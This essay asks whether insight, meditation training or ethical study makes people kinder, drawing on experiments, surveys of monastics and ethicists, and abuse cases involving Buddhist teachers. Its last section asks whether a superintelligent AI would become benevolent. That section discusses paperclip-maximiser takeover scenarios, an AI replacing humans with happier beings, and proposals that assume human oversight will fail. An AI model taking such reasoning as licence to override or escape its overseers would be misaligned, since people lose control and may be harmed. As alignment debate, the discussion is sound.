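The experiment also can't distinguish compassion from levelling down, because every dollar that participants gave up went to the charity. Someone who came to care half as much about her future self, but still cared as much as before about hungry children, would donate more.

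Bartels and colleagues say their prediction applies only to people who already want to help others. They note that someone who finds a charity repugnant would rather see her money destroyed than given to it, however little she cares about her future self. This is a very simple form of the helper claim, that weakening one motive gives another more influence, so the result depends on what the other motive is.

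It may also depend on who receives the money. In another study, people split $155 between their future selves and someone they knew. According to Chicago Booth, those who felt closer to the other person than to their future selves gave that person $10 to $20 more than they kept. They might have given less to a stranger.

Caring about one's future self can also keep people honest. In *Short horizons and tempting situations*, Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012) found that people who felt less continuity with their future selves were more tolerant of unethical business decisions. An accountant tempted to hide a loss has a strong reason not to if she imagines herself answering the auditors' questions in two years. If the person facing the auditors seems like a stranger to her, that reason is weaker, and to stay honest she would need to care about the shareholders for their own sake.

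None of these participants had to doubt that they had a self. Someone can expect her personality and goals to change a great deal while believing that she has an immortal soul. These experiments therefore test a weaker belief than no-self, though many more people hold it.

### Monastics who deny the self

Nichols and colleagues surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, who deny that there is a lasting self. The monastics rated their connection to their future selves at 6 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for Americans. 95% of the monastics said they used the absence of a lasting self to cope with the prospect of death.

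Yet they feared the destruction of the self more than any other group did. They scored 5.7 out of 7, while lay Buddhists, Hindus and Americans all averaged between 3.0 and 3.6. When the researchers asked Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist would answer, the average was 2.2.

Even more surprisingly, the monastics were much less willing than the Hindus or Americans to give up life-extending medicine for a stranger. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and could either take the only available dose of a drug that would give them six more or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. The drug might extend the stranger's life by anything from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72% kept the drug however much the stranger stood to gain, compared with 34% of Hindus, 31% of non-religious Americans and 26% of American Christians.

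The choice was hypothetical, so the monastics might behave better in reality than they predicted, or the other groups might behave worse. Nichols and colleagues also consider whether monastics kept the drug because they expected to do more good with the extra months than a random stranger would. The researchers didn't ask any lay Tibetans to make this choice, so they can't separate the effects of monastic education from those of Tibetan culture or life in exile.

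For these reasons, the survey doesn't show that believing in no-self makes people selfish. But if the belief on its own made people much more generous, we would expect some sign of it among people who study the doctrine intensively.

Nichols and colleagues prefer the explanation that the monastics still feel like lasting people. When someone remembers her first kiss, it seems to her that she was there, whatever she believes about the self. In his autobiography, the Tibetan yogi Milarepa describes returning home, finding his mother's bones under a heap of rags, and being overcome with grief. He seems to remember the grief as his own.

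This could even explain why the monastics were more afraid of death than Christians and Hindus, who expect an immortal soul to survive. The monastics believed in an afterlife about as strongly as other religious groups did, but their doctrine denies that any lasting self survives to enjoy it. If they accepted this about future lives but still felt like the same person throughout this one, death would seem to end the only self they were confident in.

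On this account, they had given up philosophical self-grasping but not the innate kind, which Buddhist philosophers think only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. All the monastics who rated their connection to the person they would be in five years chose zero, which looks more like a doctrinal answer than a report of how they felt. The survey is therefore good evidence about people who have learned the doctrine but weak evidence about people who have experienced what it describes.

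### Which claim survives?

Nobody in these studies clearly had the deep insight that contemplative traditions describe, so such insight could still be enough to make people kinder. Defenders of this claim can fairly say that neither a Tibetan education nor an hour of recordings gives people that insight. But they also need a way to recognise insight that doesn't depend on how kind the person is, or the claim will be true by definition. They might use changes in a person's sense of self during meditation, or how calmly the person faces the thought of their own death.

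For now, the sufficiency claim has almost no experimental support. The helper claim has more, mainly from the petitions in China and the donations in the experiments on future selves. Neither result is strong, and the ReSource Project found no sign that taking the Perspective module first made training in care more effective. I think the helper claim is plausible but unproven.

It also remains possible that insight and kindness merely go together, because none of these trials taught insight without ethics and found that people became more generous than a control group. The ideal experiment would need about 175 people in each of its four courses to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two of them. The total of 700 is more than twice the number who took part in the ReSource Project.

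Training in care doesn't seem to depend on insight in the same way. The people who took only the Affect module had no earlier training in attention or in observing their thoughts, but their altruistic behaviour still increased over the three months (p = 0.032). Böckler and colleagues did not detect a smaller gain in this group than among people who had already trained for three or six months.

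## Do experienced meditators and ethicists behave better?

The ReSource Project trained people for nine months, and most meditation trials last only a few weeks, but contemplative traditions usually describe deep insight as the work of decades. It therefore seems natural to study people who have gone much further, such as meditators who have spent years on retreat, teachers whose traditions recognise them as masters, and philosophers who have built careers on questions of right and wrong. Because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend three years on retreat, they have to study people who are already experts, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

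### Forty thousand hours

*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* describes how research on compassion began with Buddhist monks and other long-term practitioners, just as other research on how practice changes the brain often begins with experts such as musicians or taxi drivers. Much of this work measured brains instead of behaviour. For example, Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008) scanned expert and novice meditators while playing them sounds of distress (*Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*). We can't tell from a stronger brain response to distress whether the listener would help.

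*Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims* (McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2014) measured behaviour in 18 Tibetan Buddhist practitioners and 15 people of similar age who had never meditated. Each practitioner had completed a full-time retreat of at least three years in the Dordogne. On average, they had done about 40,000 hours of mental training, or nearly 14 years at eight hours a day.

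Everyone played three games. In each round, one player had 100 units, worth a cent each, and gave between 10 and 50 of them to a second player. The participant had 50 units and could spend some to punish the first player, who lost three units for every unit spent. In one game the participant was the second player, and in the other two they watched a stranger in that role. In the last game, participants could also compensate the stranger, who gained three units for every unit the participant spent. A computer made all the offers, but participants believed they were playing with real people.

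When the meditators received unfair offers themselves, they punished less than the other participants. When they saw a stranger receive an unfair offer, they punished about as much as the others, but matched their punishments more closely to how unfair the offer was. They also reported less anger, although they judged unequal splits to be just as unfair. So they don't seem to have become indifferent to injustice, as we might worry people who rarely get angry would.

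Taking less revenge doesn't necessarily show more kindness. Participants kept whatever they didn't spend, so letting an unfair offer pass also left them with more money. The same problem affects the Ultimatum Game, in which a player can accept a share of some money or reject it and leave both players with nothing. In one version, 26 experienced meditators accepted $1 out of $20 on 54% of trials, while 40 people who didn't meditate accepted it on 28%. The meditators may have been more forgiving, or they may just have been better at taking the dollar without getting upset.

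Compensation is a better measure of kindness because it cost the participants money, but the evidence from McCall and colleagues is weakest here. They report p = 0.03 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A standard two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The stakes were also tiny, at most 50 cents a round. And these practitioners had spent years cultivating compassion directly, so even a large difference wouldn't show what insight contributed.

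### Who goes on a three-year retreat?

In a hypothetical town of 2,000 people, half are unusually forgiving. Over the years, 4% of the forgiving people and 1% of the others go on a long retreat, which makes 40 forgiving retreatants and 10 others. Researchers who test the retreatants will find that 80% are forgiving, compared with half of the town, even if the retreat didn't change anybody.

This is self-selection, and matching the groups on age and intelligence, as McCall and colleagues did, doesn't remove it. Self-selection also continues after the retreat begins. Someone who finds that months of silence make her cold or miserable will probably leave, so she won't be among the experts researchers study ten years later.

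McCall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of training from the dispositions of people who choose it. They argue that training probably explains part of the difference, because short courses have produced similar behaviour in randomised trials. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether 40,000 hours of practice had much more effect than the first 40.

Some people are extremely generous without any contemplative training. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, in *Neural Responses Underlying Extraordinary Altruists' Generosity for Socially Distant Others*, studied people who had made exceptional sacrifices for strangers, such as donating a kidney. Their brain responses suggested that they valued other people's welfare more, rather than working harder to overcome selfishness. Training in loving-kindness meditation did not make ordinary participants more generous.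 If people like these donors are also more likely to spend years practising compassion, expert meditators could be more generous than other people for reasons that have little to do with meditation.

In *Intensive meditation training influences emotional responses to suffering* (2015), Erika Rosenberg and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to a three-month intensive retreat or a waiting list. Everyone had wanted to go, so self-selection can't easily explain a difference between the groups. All of them already had considerable meditation experience, according to *Intensive meditation training seems to enhance people's compassion* (Fradera, 2016). The retreat mainly trained attention, with some practice in loving-kindness and compassion.

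Afterwards, participants watched films of human suffering while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had been on the retreat were four times more likely to show sympathetic sadness. They also showed less anger, contempt and disgust, which can discourage people from helping. Few people can fake the small facial movements that show these emotions. But the participants had no opportunity to help anyone, and the retreat included philosophical teaching as well as meditation.

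Some of the films showed soldiers describing atrocities they had committed. Less disgust might make a viewer more willing to help a suffering soldier, but it might also make her less likely to object to what he did. The Dordogne practitioners' behaviour is mildly reassuring, because they punished unfairness towards strangers despite feeling less angry about it.

Fradera also reports that people who spent more of their free time on practices such as loving-kindness showed more sympathy. This could again be self-selection. They chose how to spend that time, and the most sympathetic people may have been the ones who enjoyed those practices.

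Hours of practice are also an imperfect guide to insight, since a meditator can presumably repeat the same mistakes for decades. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* (Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes long-term meditators, whom researchers identify by hours, from advanced meditators, who have reached particular states or lasting changes in how they experience themselves. The review included people with at least 1,500 hours of practice, and it notes that most studies don't clearly describe what their participants have attained.

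### Teachers their traditions recognised

Recognised teachers might seem to avoid this problem, because a tradition has vouched for them. Some have nevertheless seriously harmed their students.

In 2017, eight former students of the Tibetan Buddhist teacher Sogyal Lakar, better known as Sogyal Rinpoche, accused him of abuse. Rigpa, the international Buddhist organisation he founded, hired a law firm to investigate. Baxter (2018), in *Outcome of an Investigation into Allegations Made Against Sogyal Lakar*, concluded that he had more likely than not subjected some students in his inner circle to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Of her 22 witnesses, 13 said he had hit them. Their accounts ranged from a tap with a backscratcher to more than 200 beatings.

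Baxter didn't uphold every allegation. Sogyal, who had cancer, did not give her an interview. He wrote that he had never intended to cause harm. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2020) also found that he had abused students, and that senior people in the charity had known of at least some of the problems and failed to act. The Commission barred two former trustees from running charities. Rigpa's later trustees in Britain accept Baxter's findings, according to Rigpa UK's *Safeguarding & Governance Report*.

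Shambhala (2019), another Buddhist organisation, released the results of an investigation it had commissioned into its leader, Sakyong Mipham, and others. The investigator found that he had committed sexual misconduct in one case. In a second, she found that he had more likely than not tried to have sexual relations with a student, which would be misconduct for someone in his position. She made no finding of sexual assault in that case and did not substantiate some of the other allegations.

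In both organisations, what students learned made mistreatment harder to recognise. A former Rigpa instructor told Baxter that students learned to see Sogyal's outbursts as "wrathful compassion". They also learned to treat their disgust at watching him humiliate someone as a passing thought and let it go. This seems to have weakened reactions that might have led them to intervene, much as a breathing exercise can weaken guilt that would have led someone to apologise. At Shambhala, a woman whom the Sakyong groped and kissed without her consent had learned to see him as a perfect being, and wondered whether he was testing her.

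These cases refute the idea that recognition by a contemplative tradition guarantees good conduct, but we can't infer from them how common abuse is, because the investigations began with complaints. To find out whether meditation teachers abuse people more or less often than others do, researchers would need to know how many teachers there are, how many have abused someone, and the same figures for people with similar power, such as priests or sports coaches. Baxter also saw evidence that many of Sogyal's students felt they had benefited greatly from his teaching.

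Recognition can also have little to do with insight. The Sakyong, for instance, inherited the leadership of Shambhala from his father. An organisation may choose a leader for his family, his charisma or his ability to raise money, and then describe him as wise.

### Zen and Japan's wars

Many Zen teachers supported Japanese militarism before and during the Second World War, as the Zen priest and historian Brian Victoria documents in *Zen at War* (1997). Some had strong reputations for insight, including Harada Daiun Sōgaku, a demanding teacher who trained students to reach awakening. In 1939 he wrote that a soldier who obeys an order to "march: tramp, tramp, or shoot: bang, bang" expresses the highest wisdom.

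These teachers claimed that Zen supported what the army was doing, so they were not simply failing to live up to their own ideals. Some of them argued that a soldier without a self has nothing to protect, so he can obey orders and die without hesitation. This argument weakens a soldier's concern for his own survival, but replaces it with loyalty to the emperor rather than compassion for the people he is shooting at. This is what we might expect if weakening self-concern merely gives a person's other motives more influence.

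Victoria's critics argue that he quotes selectively, especially in his account of the scholar D. T. Suzuki. Most other Japanese institutions also supported the war, and opposing it was dangerous, so the history doesn't show that Zen made anyone more warlike than their neighbours. But the Sōtō school, a main branch of Japanese Zen, apologised in 1992 for its part in the war. If deep insight reliably let people see through their society's prejudices, we would expect many more Zen masters to have opposed the war.

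### Did they lack real insight?

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that none of these men had real insight, because someone who had truly seen through the self would not hit two attendants for forgetting to put food in his car. This reply has some merit. Buddhist traditions distinguish a first glimpse of no-self from full awakening, and many teachers say that old habits survive the glimpse. Institutions also make mistakes about who has insight, so it is fair to question their judgement when someone they recognised keeps behaving badly.

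The reply becomes a problem when bad conduct is the only evidence that insight was missing. Suppose a company claims that its pill always cures headaches and that any patient who still has a headache can't have swallowed it. No patient could prove the company wrong. The excuse would be reasonable if doctors tested each patient's blood for the drug before asking about her head, because they could then check whether she had taken the pill.

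People who argue that insight makes people kinder need a way to measure insight separately from kindness, something like the blood test. Experienced teachers could interview 200 long-term meditators and rate the depth of their insight without knowing how they treat other people. Researchers could then measure how much each meditator gives up to help a stranger, and ask the meditator's former partners, employees and students how the meditator treated them. If the meditators with the highest ratings were no kinder than the others, defenders of insight would have to accept that as evidence against their view. The interviewers would need to ignore how kind a meditator seemed during the interview, which might be difficult.

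One of the researchers who surveyed Tibetan monastics made a prediction of this kind. Bodhipaksa, a Buddhist teacher and author, asked whether the results might reflect the inexperience of novices. The researcher answered that time spent as a monastic made no difference, but expected "a reversal of the effect" in people who had meditated seriously for a long time. This is a good version of the reply because the researcher specified in advance whom to test and what the result should be.

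Defenders of the link between insight and kindness argue that a cruel teacher can't have had insight. A loyal student who appeals to "wrathful compassion" starts from the belief that the teacher has insight and concludes that he can't have been cruel. Both arguments rule out a cruel teacher with insight in advance, so no teacher's behavior could count as evidence against the link.

Even if Sogyal and Harada lacked real insight, students who spent years with them couldn't tell. In that case, a beginner who wants a kind teacher would do better to find out how a teacher treats people than to ask how enlightened he is.

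### Professors of ethics

Ethics professors spend years studying arguments about what people owe each other. If better moral understanding makes people behave better, their behavior should show some sign of it.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, giving to charity, answering students' emails, belonging to academic societies and answering surveys honestly. For some of these, they could also check what people actually did.

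Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports that ethicists held themselves to somewhat stricter standards but did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. They also weren't consistently better at living up to their own views. Compared with the other groups, their behaviour matched their stated attitudes most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

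The researchers also sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, ethicists answered 62% of them and professors outside philosophy answered 58%, a difference that was not significant. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered about 64% of the researchers' emails.

Opinion and behaviour differed most strikingly on meat. About 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those professors, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) says that Schwitzgebel calls this "cheeseburger ethics", after an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes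 to the cafeteria for a burger.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They concluded that ethicists had stronger moral views but "did not differ in their moral behavior or attitude-behavior consistency" (quoted in Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*). The one exception was that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

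With groups of this size, the American survey would miss a true difference of ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question about half the time, so ethicists could be slightly better than other professors. But if studying ethics made people much better, the survey would probably have detected it on at least one of the eight issues. Self-selection also complicates the comparison, because people who find it hard to be good may be especially drawn to ethics, and studying it may have brought them up to about average.

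Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see their findings as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has substantial power over moral opinions and conduct, though they don't treat the question as settled. The results don't refute motivational internalism, which requires only that a moral judgment bring some motivation to act on it. The professor in the cafeteria may feel reluctant to eat the burger but still eat it because the desire for it is stronger.

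### Less meat after class

Schwitzgebel later found a case in which moral argument did seem to change behaviour. With Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, he ran an experiment in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). They assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion.

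The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that had studied charity. Students had no reason to think about the researchers while buying lunch. A separate test of food choices using vouchers detected no effect, but few students used the vouchers.

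The video might have upset students without persuading them, so the team ran a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. Everyone in the classes read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, but only half watched footage of factory farms. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat again fell, from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant among students who hadn't taken the classes. The footage had no detectable effect on students' opinions, though it may have affected what they bought. This study had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes, and its comparison group was not randomised.

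These results conflict less with the findings about professors than they seem to. The survey of professors could not reliably detect a difference as small as a fall of seven percentage points, and the ethicists did report eating meat a little less often than professors outside philosophy. Meat may also be an unusually easy case, because the argument is for one specific change and the vegetarian option is often on the same menu. Giving away a tenth of one's income is much harder and may take more than a good argument.

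Rachels starts from the premise that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason, then describes how much suffering factory farms cause. Most students probably accepted the premise before the class, so the result fits the helper claim at least as well as the sufficiency claim.

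## Why do some people expect a wise AI to be benevolent?

Some people expect a sufficiently wise AI to be free of the ignorance and self-centredness that lead people to harm each other. They also expect it to act on its moral conclusions, unlike an ethics professor who concludes that eating meat is wrong but still eats it. The convergence claim is that such an AI would become benevolent, perhaps even if nobody had given it kind goals. People argue for this in very different ways, so an objection that refutes one argument may not affect the others. Some of the arguments support only the weaker claim that kindness would be easier to build into a wise AI.

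The kind of benevolence matters. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) describes a distinction Joshua Fox drew in a talk between instrumental and axiomatic benevolence. An instrumentally benevolent agent is kind because others can watch, reward and punish it, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because customers would notice. An axiomatically benevolent agent values kindness for itself. People may be unable to reward or punish a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, so they would need it to care about them for their own sake.

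### Discovering what matters

A standard example in discussions of AI risk is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. To outwit people, it would probably have to understand human moral philosophy better than any philosopher. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that it might never use that understanding to question its goal, but he says this is not a trivial assumption. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that if better reasoning helps people take an impartial view, there is some reason to expect superintelligent beings to take one too.

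The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want, and relieving suffering is one of them.
2. A sufficiently good reasoner would discover this.
3. The discovery would motivate the reasoner to act on it.
4. The new motivation would be strong enough to displace the goals it started with.

The first premise is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

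People who think an AI would discover moral facts often compare morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a mathematical truth, yet an AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, so they argue that it could work out moral facts too. One difference is that a false mathematical claim contradicts other things the AI knows, while a plan to fill the galaxy with paperclips may not.

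Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This seems crazy, but he isn't wrong about any ordinary fact. He knows how much the agony will hurt and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. More intelligence wouldn't obviously change his preference if intelligence means having accurate beliefs and making effective plans. If it also means wanting the right things, then "an intelligent AI would want the right things" is true by definition.

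Defenders of this view reply that reasoning does more than remove contradictions. People have overcome strong instincts, such as disgust at harmless behaviour, by reflecting on them, and an AI could presumably do the same. But people who reflect on their instincts already care about their own pain and usually about someone else's. It's much less clear how reflection would change an agent that had never cared about either.

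The expectation depends mostly on the step from knowing what is right to wanting to do it. Motivational internalism is relevant to this step because it links moral judgment to motivation. That link is easiest to explain if a moral judgment is partly a desire, so that someone who calls cruelty wrong is partly expressing opposition to it. But in that case, an AI that doesn't oppose cruelty can't sincerely judge it wrong, however much the AI knows. It could still predict which acts people call wrong, just as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

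Realists more often treat moral judgments as ordinary beliefs about facts. If they are right, an AI could reach these judgments by reasoning, but it's harder to see why the judgments would always motivate it. Some philosophers defend both realism and internalism, and the argument from moral discovery works only if both views are true.

Even if internalism is right, an AI could judge an act wrong and do it anyway, like the professor with the burger. A common reply is that people act against their better judgment out of weakness, and that a fully rational AI would not. This reply works only if the AI's moral judgment determines what it has most reason to do. If reasons depend on desires, and the AI's strongest desire is to make paperclips, then making them is not a sign of weakness, even if the AI judges it wrong.

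The AI might also discover a morality that is bad for humans. If it is true that agents should produce as much happiness as possible, for example, an AI that acted on this might replace people with beings that get more happiness from the same resources. Some defenders of the argument accept this and say that if it were best, nobody ought to prevent it. Their view is consistent, but most people who imagine a benevolent AI hope for a different outcome.

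### Feeling everyone's pain

In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, the British philosopher David Pearce calls the usual idea of intelligence "mind-blind" because IQ tests ignore the ability to understand other people. He bases his argument for benevolence on what it takes to understand another mind fully.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) answers the objection that some sociopaths are clever and know perfectly well that their victims suffer. He argues that knowing about suffering comes in degrees. A sociopath may know that his victim is in pain in roughly the way that someone born blind knows that tomatoes are red. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia are at the other extreme, because they feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched.

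Pearce uses "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that fully understands both the formal and the subjective side of other minds. He thinks it would have something like mirror-touch synaesthesia for every kind of experience, so it could no more wantonly hurt people than they could wantonly hurt themselves. On this view, selfishness is an intellectual mistake. Each person's experience makes the world seem to centre on her, and evolution favoured this illusion because it helped her ancestors reproduce. Pearce's conclusion is close to Śāntideva's, but it depends on the superintelligence vividly sharing other people's experiences instead of on an argument about who owns them.

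The expectation that a wise AI would be benevolent depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes an interviewee who says that a being which doesn't grasp that others are as real as itself is ignorant, and that "by definition a super-intelligence is not ignorant". On this view, a machine that felt nothing for anyone would not be a superintelligence, even if it could outplan all of humanity.

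Pearce accepts that an insentient machine might turn all available matter into something blissful or something in agony, without knowing that the difference mattered. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) describes digital computers as "zombies", meaning that they have no experiences, and expects full-spectrum superintelligence to come from the genetically enhanced descendants of humans. His argument is therefore mostly about future biological minds, and people who cite it as a reason to relax about AI are using it in a way he didn't intend.

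In a comment on the 2019 article, G Gordon Worley III objects that the argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to model itself. A mind with separate machinery for modeling itself and modeling others could predict someone's screams without feeling anything. Someone replying to the comment grants that such an AI could take over the world, but says it wouldn't count as full-spectrum because it couldn't understand every subjective point of view. This defends the definition but doesn't answer Worley's worry about what a real superintelligence would do.

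Feeling someone's pain may not lead an agent to help them. A nurse who feels every patient's pain could relieve her own by giving them morphine or by leaving the ward. A superintelligence might be able to switch off the synaesthesia that makes it feel others' pain. Pearce could reply that it would be choosing ignorance, but an agent that only wants its own pain to stop may be happy with that choice. To rule that choice out, the agent would have to care about the person in pain as well as about what it feels itself.

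One of his own predictions also fits the helper claim better than the sufficiency claim. He thinks that if people today could read each other's minds, most relationships would "collapse in acrimony", because so many private thoughts are ill-natured. He blames this on the limits of human minds, which a full-spectrum superintelligence wouldn't share. But the prediction still suggests that access to other minds does the most good among people who already wish each other well.

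He also doubts that a superintelligence that was benevolent in this way would want humans to go on existing in their present form, as violent apes that eat meat, and suggests that it might rebuild a person as "a blissful smart angel".

### Intelligence as care

Perhaps indifference would stop an AI from becoming very intelligent in the first place. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, argue for a close link between intelligence and care, using three definitions that apply to anything from a bacterium to a robot:

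- Stress is the gap between how things are and how they would be at their best for the agent.
- Care is concern for relieving stress.
- Intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.

They then compare agents by their cognitive light cones, meaning the range in space and time of the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, with a little memory and foresight. A dog probably can't care about events two months from now and 100 miles away, while people can care about events after their own deaths. A bodhisattva's vow has no limits in space or time, so her range of care becomes infinite. If the range of an agent's care determines its intelligence, the vow also makes unlimited intelligence possible.

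Doctor and colleagues also have a biological model of how concern might spread. Many cells connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell to the next. When an injury causes a burst of calcium, nothing in the signal shows which cell it came from, so a neighbouring cell responds as if the injury were its own. The cells cooperate because the "self" that each one protects has grown, not because any of them has become less selfish. When cells lose these connections, they may start to treat the rest of the body as part of their surroundings, as happens in cancer.

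Cooperation can arise without kindness, and cooperation among an agent's parts need not extend to others. A tiger's cells cooperate, for example, but the tiger still eats deer. An AI made of many cooperating parts could similarly harm people unless someone connected people's welfare to its own signals.

The definitions cause a similar problem. In this technical sense, an agent can "care" about anything it works to bring about. Doctor and colleagues compare stress with the negative reward that trains some AI systems, so a program that learns chess by trial and error "cares" about winning. A machine that plans to turn distant galaxies into paperclips would have an enormous range of care without any compassion.

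One of two difficult cases they consider is a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone in all of space and time for his own pleasure. They reply that his goals are narrower than they seem, because one person's wishes are limited and predictable, whereas a bodhisattva has to discover and respond to the different needs of countless beings.

The other is Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture, whom they imagine vowing to prevent every being from awakening. Māra isn't selfish, and his goal has the same infinite range as the bodhisattva's. They answer that he only wants to keep things as they are, which requires less measuring and changing than helping everyone to flourish. This seems doubtful, because universal malice might be just as demanding as universal kindness. For example, a censor who wants to stop every new idea in a country has to understand what people are thinking, anticipate what they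 will think next and keep adapting as they find ways around him.

Wanting to do a great deal also doesn't make an agent able to do it. A seven-year-old who vows to end all suffering doesn't become much more intelligent by making the vow. Doctor and colleagues allow for this by drawing a small cone for what a new bodhisattva can physically affect inside an infinite sphere of what she cares about, but the size of that sphere measures her ambition more than her intelligence.

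They argue mainly that care leads to intelligence, while the convergence claim needs intelligence to lead to care. They also consider that opposite direction, and suggest that an agent that wanted only to know everything would have no drive to change anything, so perhaps only a caring agent could become superintelligent. An agent would certainly need some drive to become superintelligent, but it could be ambition, curiosity or a reward for correct answers, none of which has to include concern for anyone.

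The idea works better as advice to designers, which is also how the paper presents the bodhisattva vow. In a later article for Buddhistdoor Global, Thomas Doctor offers the bodhisattva as an ideal for AI development, on the condition that "care fuels intelligence". If giving a system wider concern also made it more capable, companies would have a commercial reason to do it. That would be very good news, although someone would still have to build that concern into the system.

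### One sentient being to another

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a more cautious argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He said this may be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient.

His reason is that people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way. He thinks this overlap gives rise to empathy and explains why people feel something for animals, though arguably not enough. A sentient AI under the same pressure to be efficient might come to feel for other sentient beings.

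This argument also depends on shared machinery leading to concern. A traditional chess program is a counterexample. It scores its opponent's position with the same function it uses for its own, with the sign reversed. The machinery is almost entirely shared, yet the program uses it to make the opponent lose. Con artists may do something similar when they ask themselves what would win their own trust.

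Sutskever could reply that a chess program has no feelings to share, and that only one side can win at chess. Feeling a faint version of someone else's fear might well be different from calculating their next move. But this reply makes his argument depend on the AI being sentient, having feelings that resemble those of humans, and using those feelings to understand people. Nobody knows how to guarantee any of these. A system that had learned about human distress mainly from text might predict it very well without using feelings of its own.

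The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that humans could lose out even if the plan succeeded, because there may eventually be trillions of sentient AIs. With a trillion AIs and 8 billion people, humans would make up about 0.8% of sentient beings. An AI that cared equally about all of them might reasonably decide most questions in favour of the other AIs.

Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but said that companies should have it on a short list of ideas to consider. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, because people "might not like the results" if a sufficiently powerful AI pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly. He expects fellow feeling to make it easier to build AI that cares about sentient life, but he said that for the first very powerful systems "this also needs to be achieved".

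### Would unkind minds fail?

Some writers expect kindness to prevail because cooperation works. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* applies this idea to superintelligence descended from today's language models. The essay grants that a brilliant but indifferent machine is logically possible, but considers it an unlikely outcome for this family of systems. It argues that complex systems tend towards cooperation, and that models of this lineage would carry the deep structure of human values. On this view, the greater danger comes earlier, from people who use narrower AI to concentrate power.

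A possible outcome may not be a likely one, and the way developers train an AI surely affects what it will want. But human writing contains war propaganda and instructions for fraud as well as kindness, so a model trained on all of it would learn about both. Cooperation also tends to last when each side has something the other needs, so two superintelligences might cooperate very well with each other and still ignore everyone else.

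Fox made a similar point using humans' treatment of horses as an example. Cannon answers that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a more hopeful trend. He also asks whether an AI could be superintelligent if it pursued a goal in a way that destroyed the conditions the goal depends on. An AI that wants to win at chess needs an opponent. However, it could play against copies of itself, so this goal gives it a reason to preserve chess players but not people. Cannon still agrees with Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence emerging by itself and that developers should engineer it carefully.

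### Building care in

Laukkonen and colleagues worry that external rules and human oversight will fail once an AI is much more intelligent than its overseers. They would rather use four principles from Buddhism to give it a "Wise World Model", a way of understanding itself and its surroundings that is meant to keep it kind when nobody can control it.

| Principle | What the AI would do | What this should achieve |
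|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Monitor its own computations and subgoals | Catch a harmful subgoal before acting on it |
| Emptiness | Treat its goals and beliefs as provisional | Avoid pursuing one goal at any cost |
| Non-duality | Model itself and its surroundings as one interdependent process | Have less reason to exploit or fight others |
| Boundless care | Treat others' suffering as an error to correct | Actively help, beyond avoiding harm |

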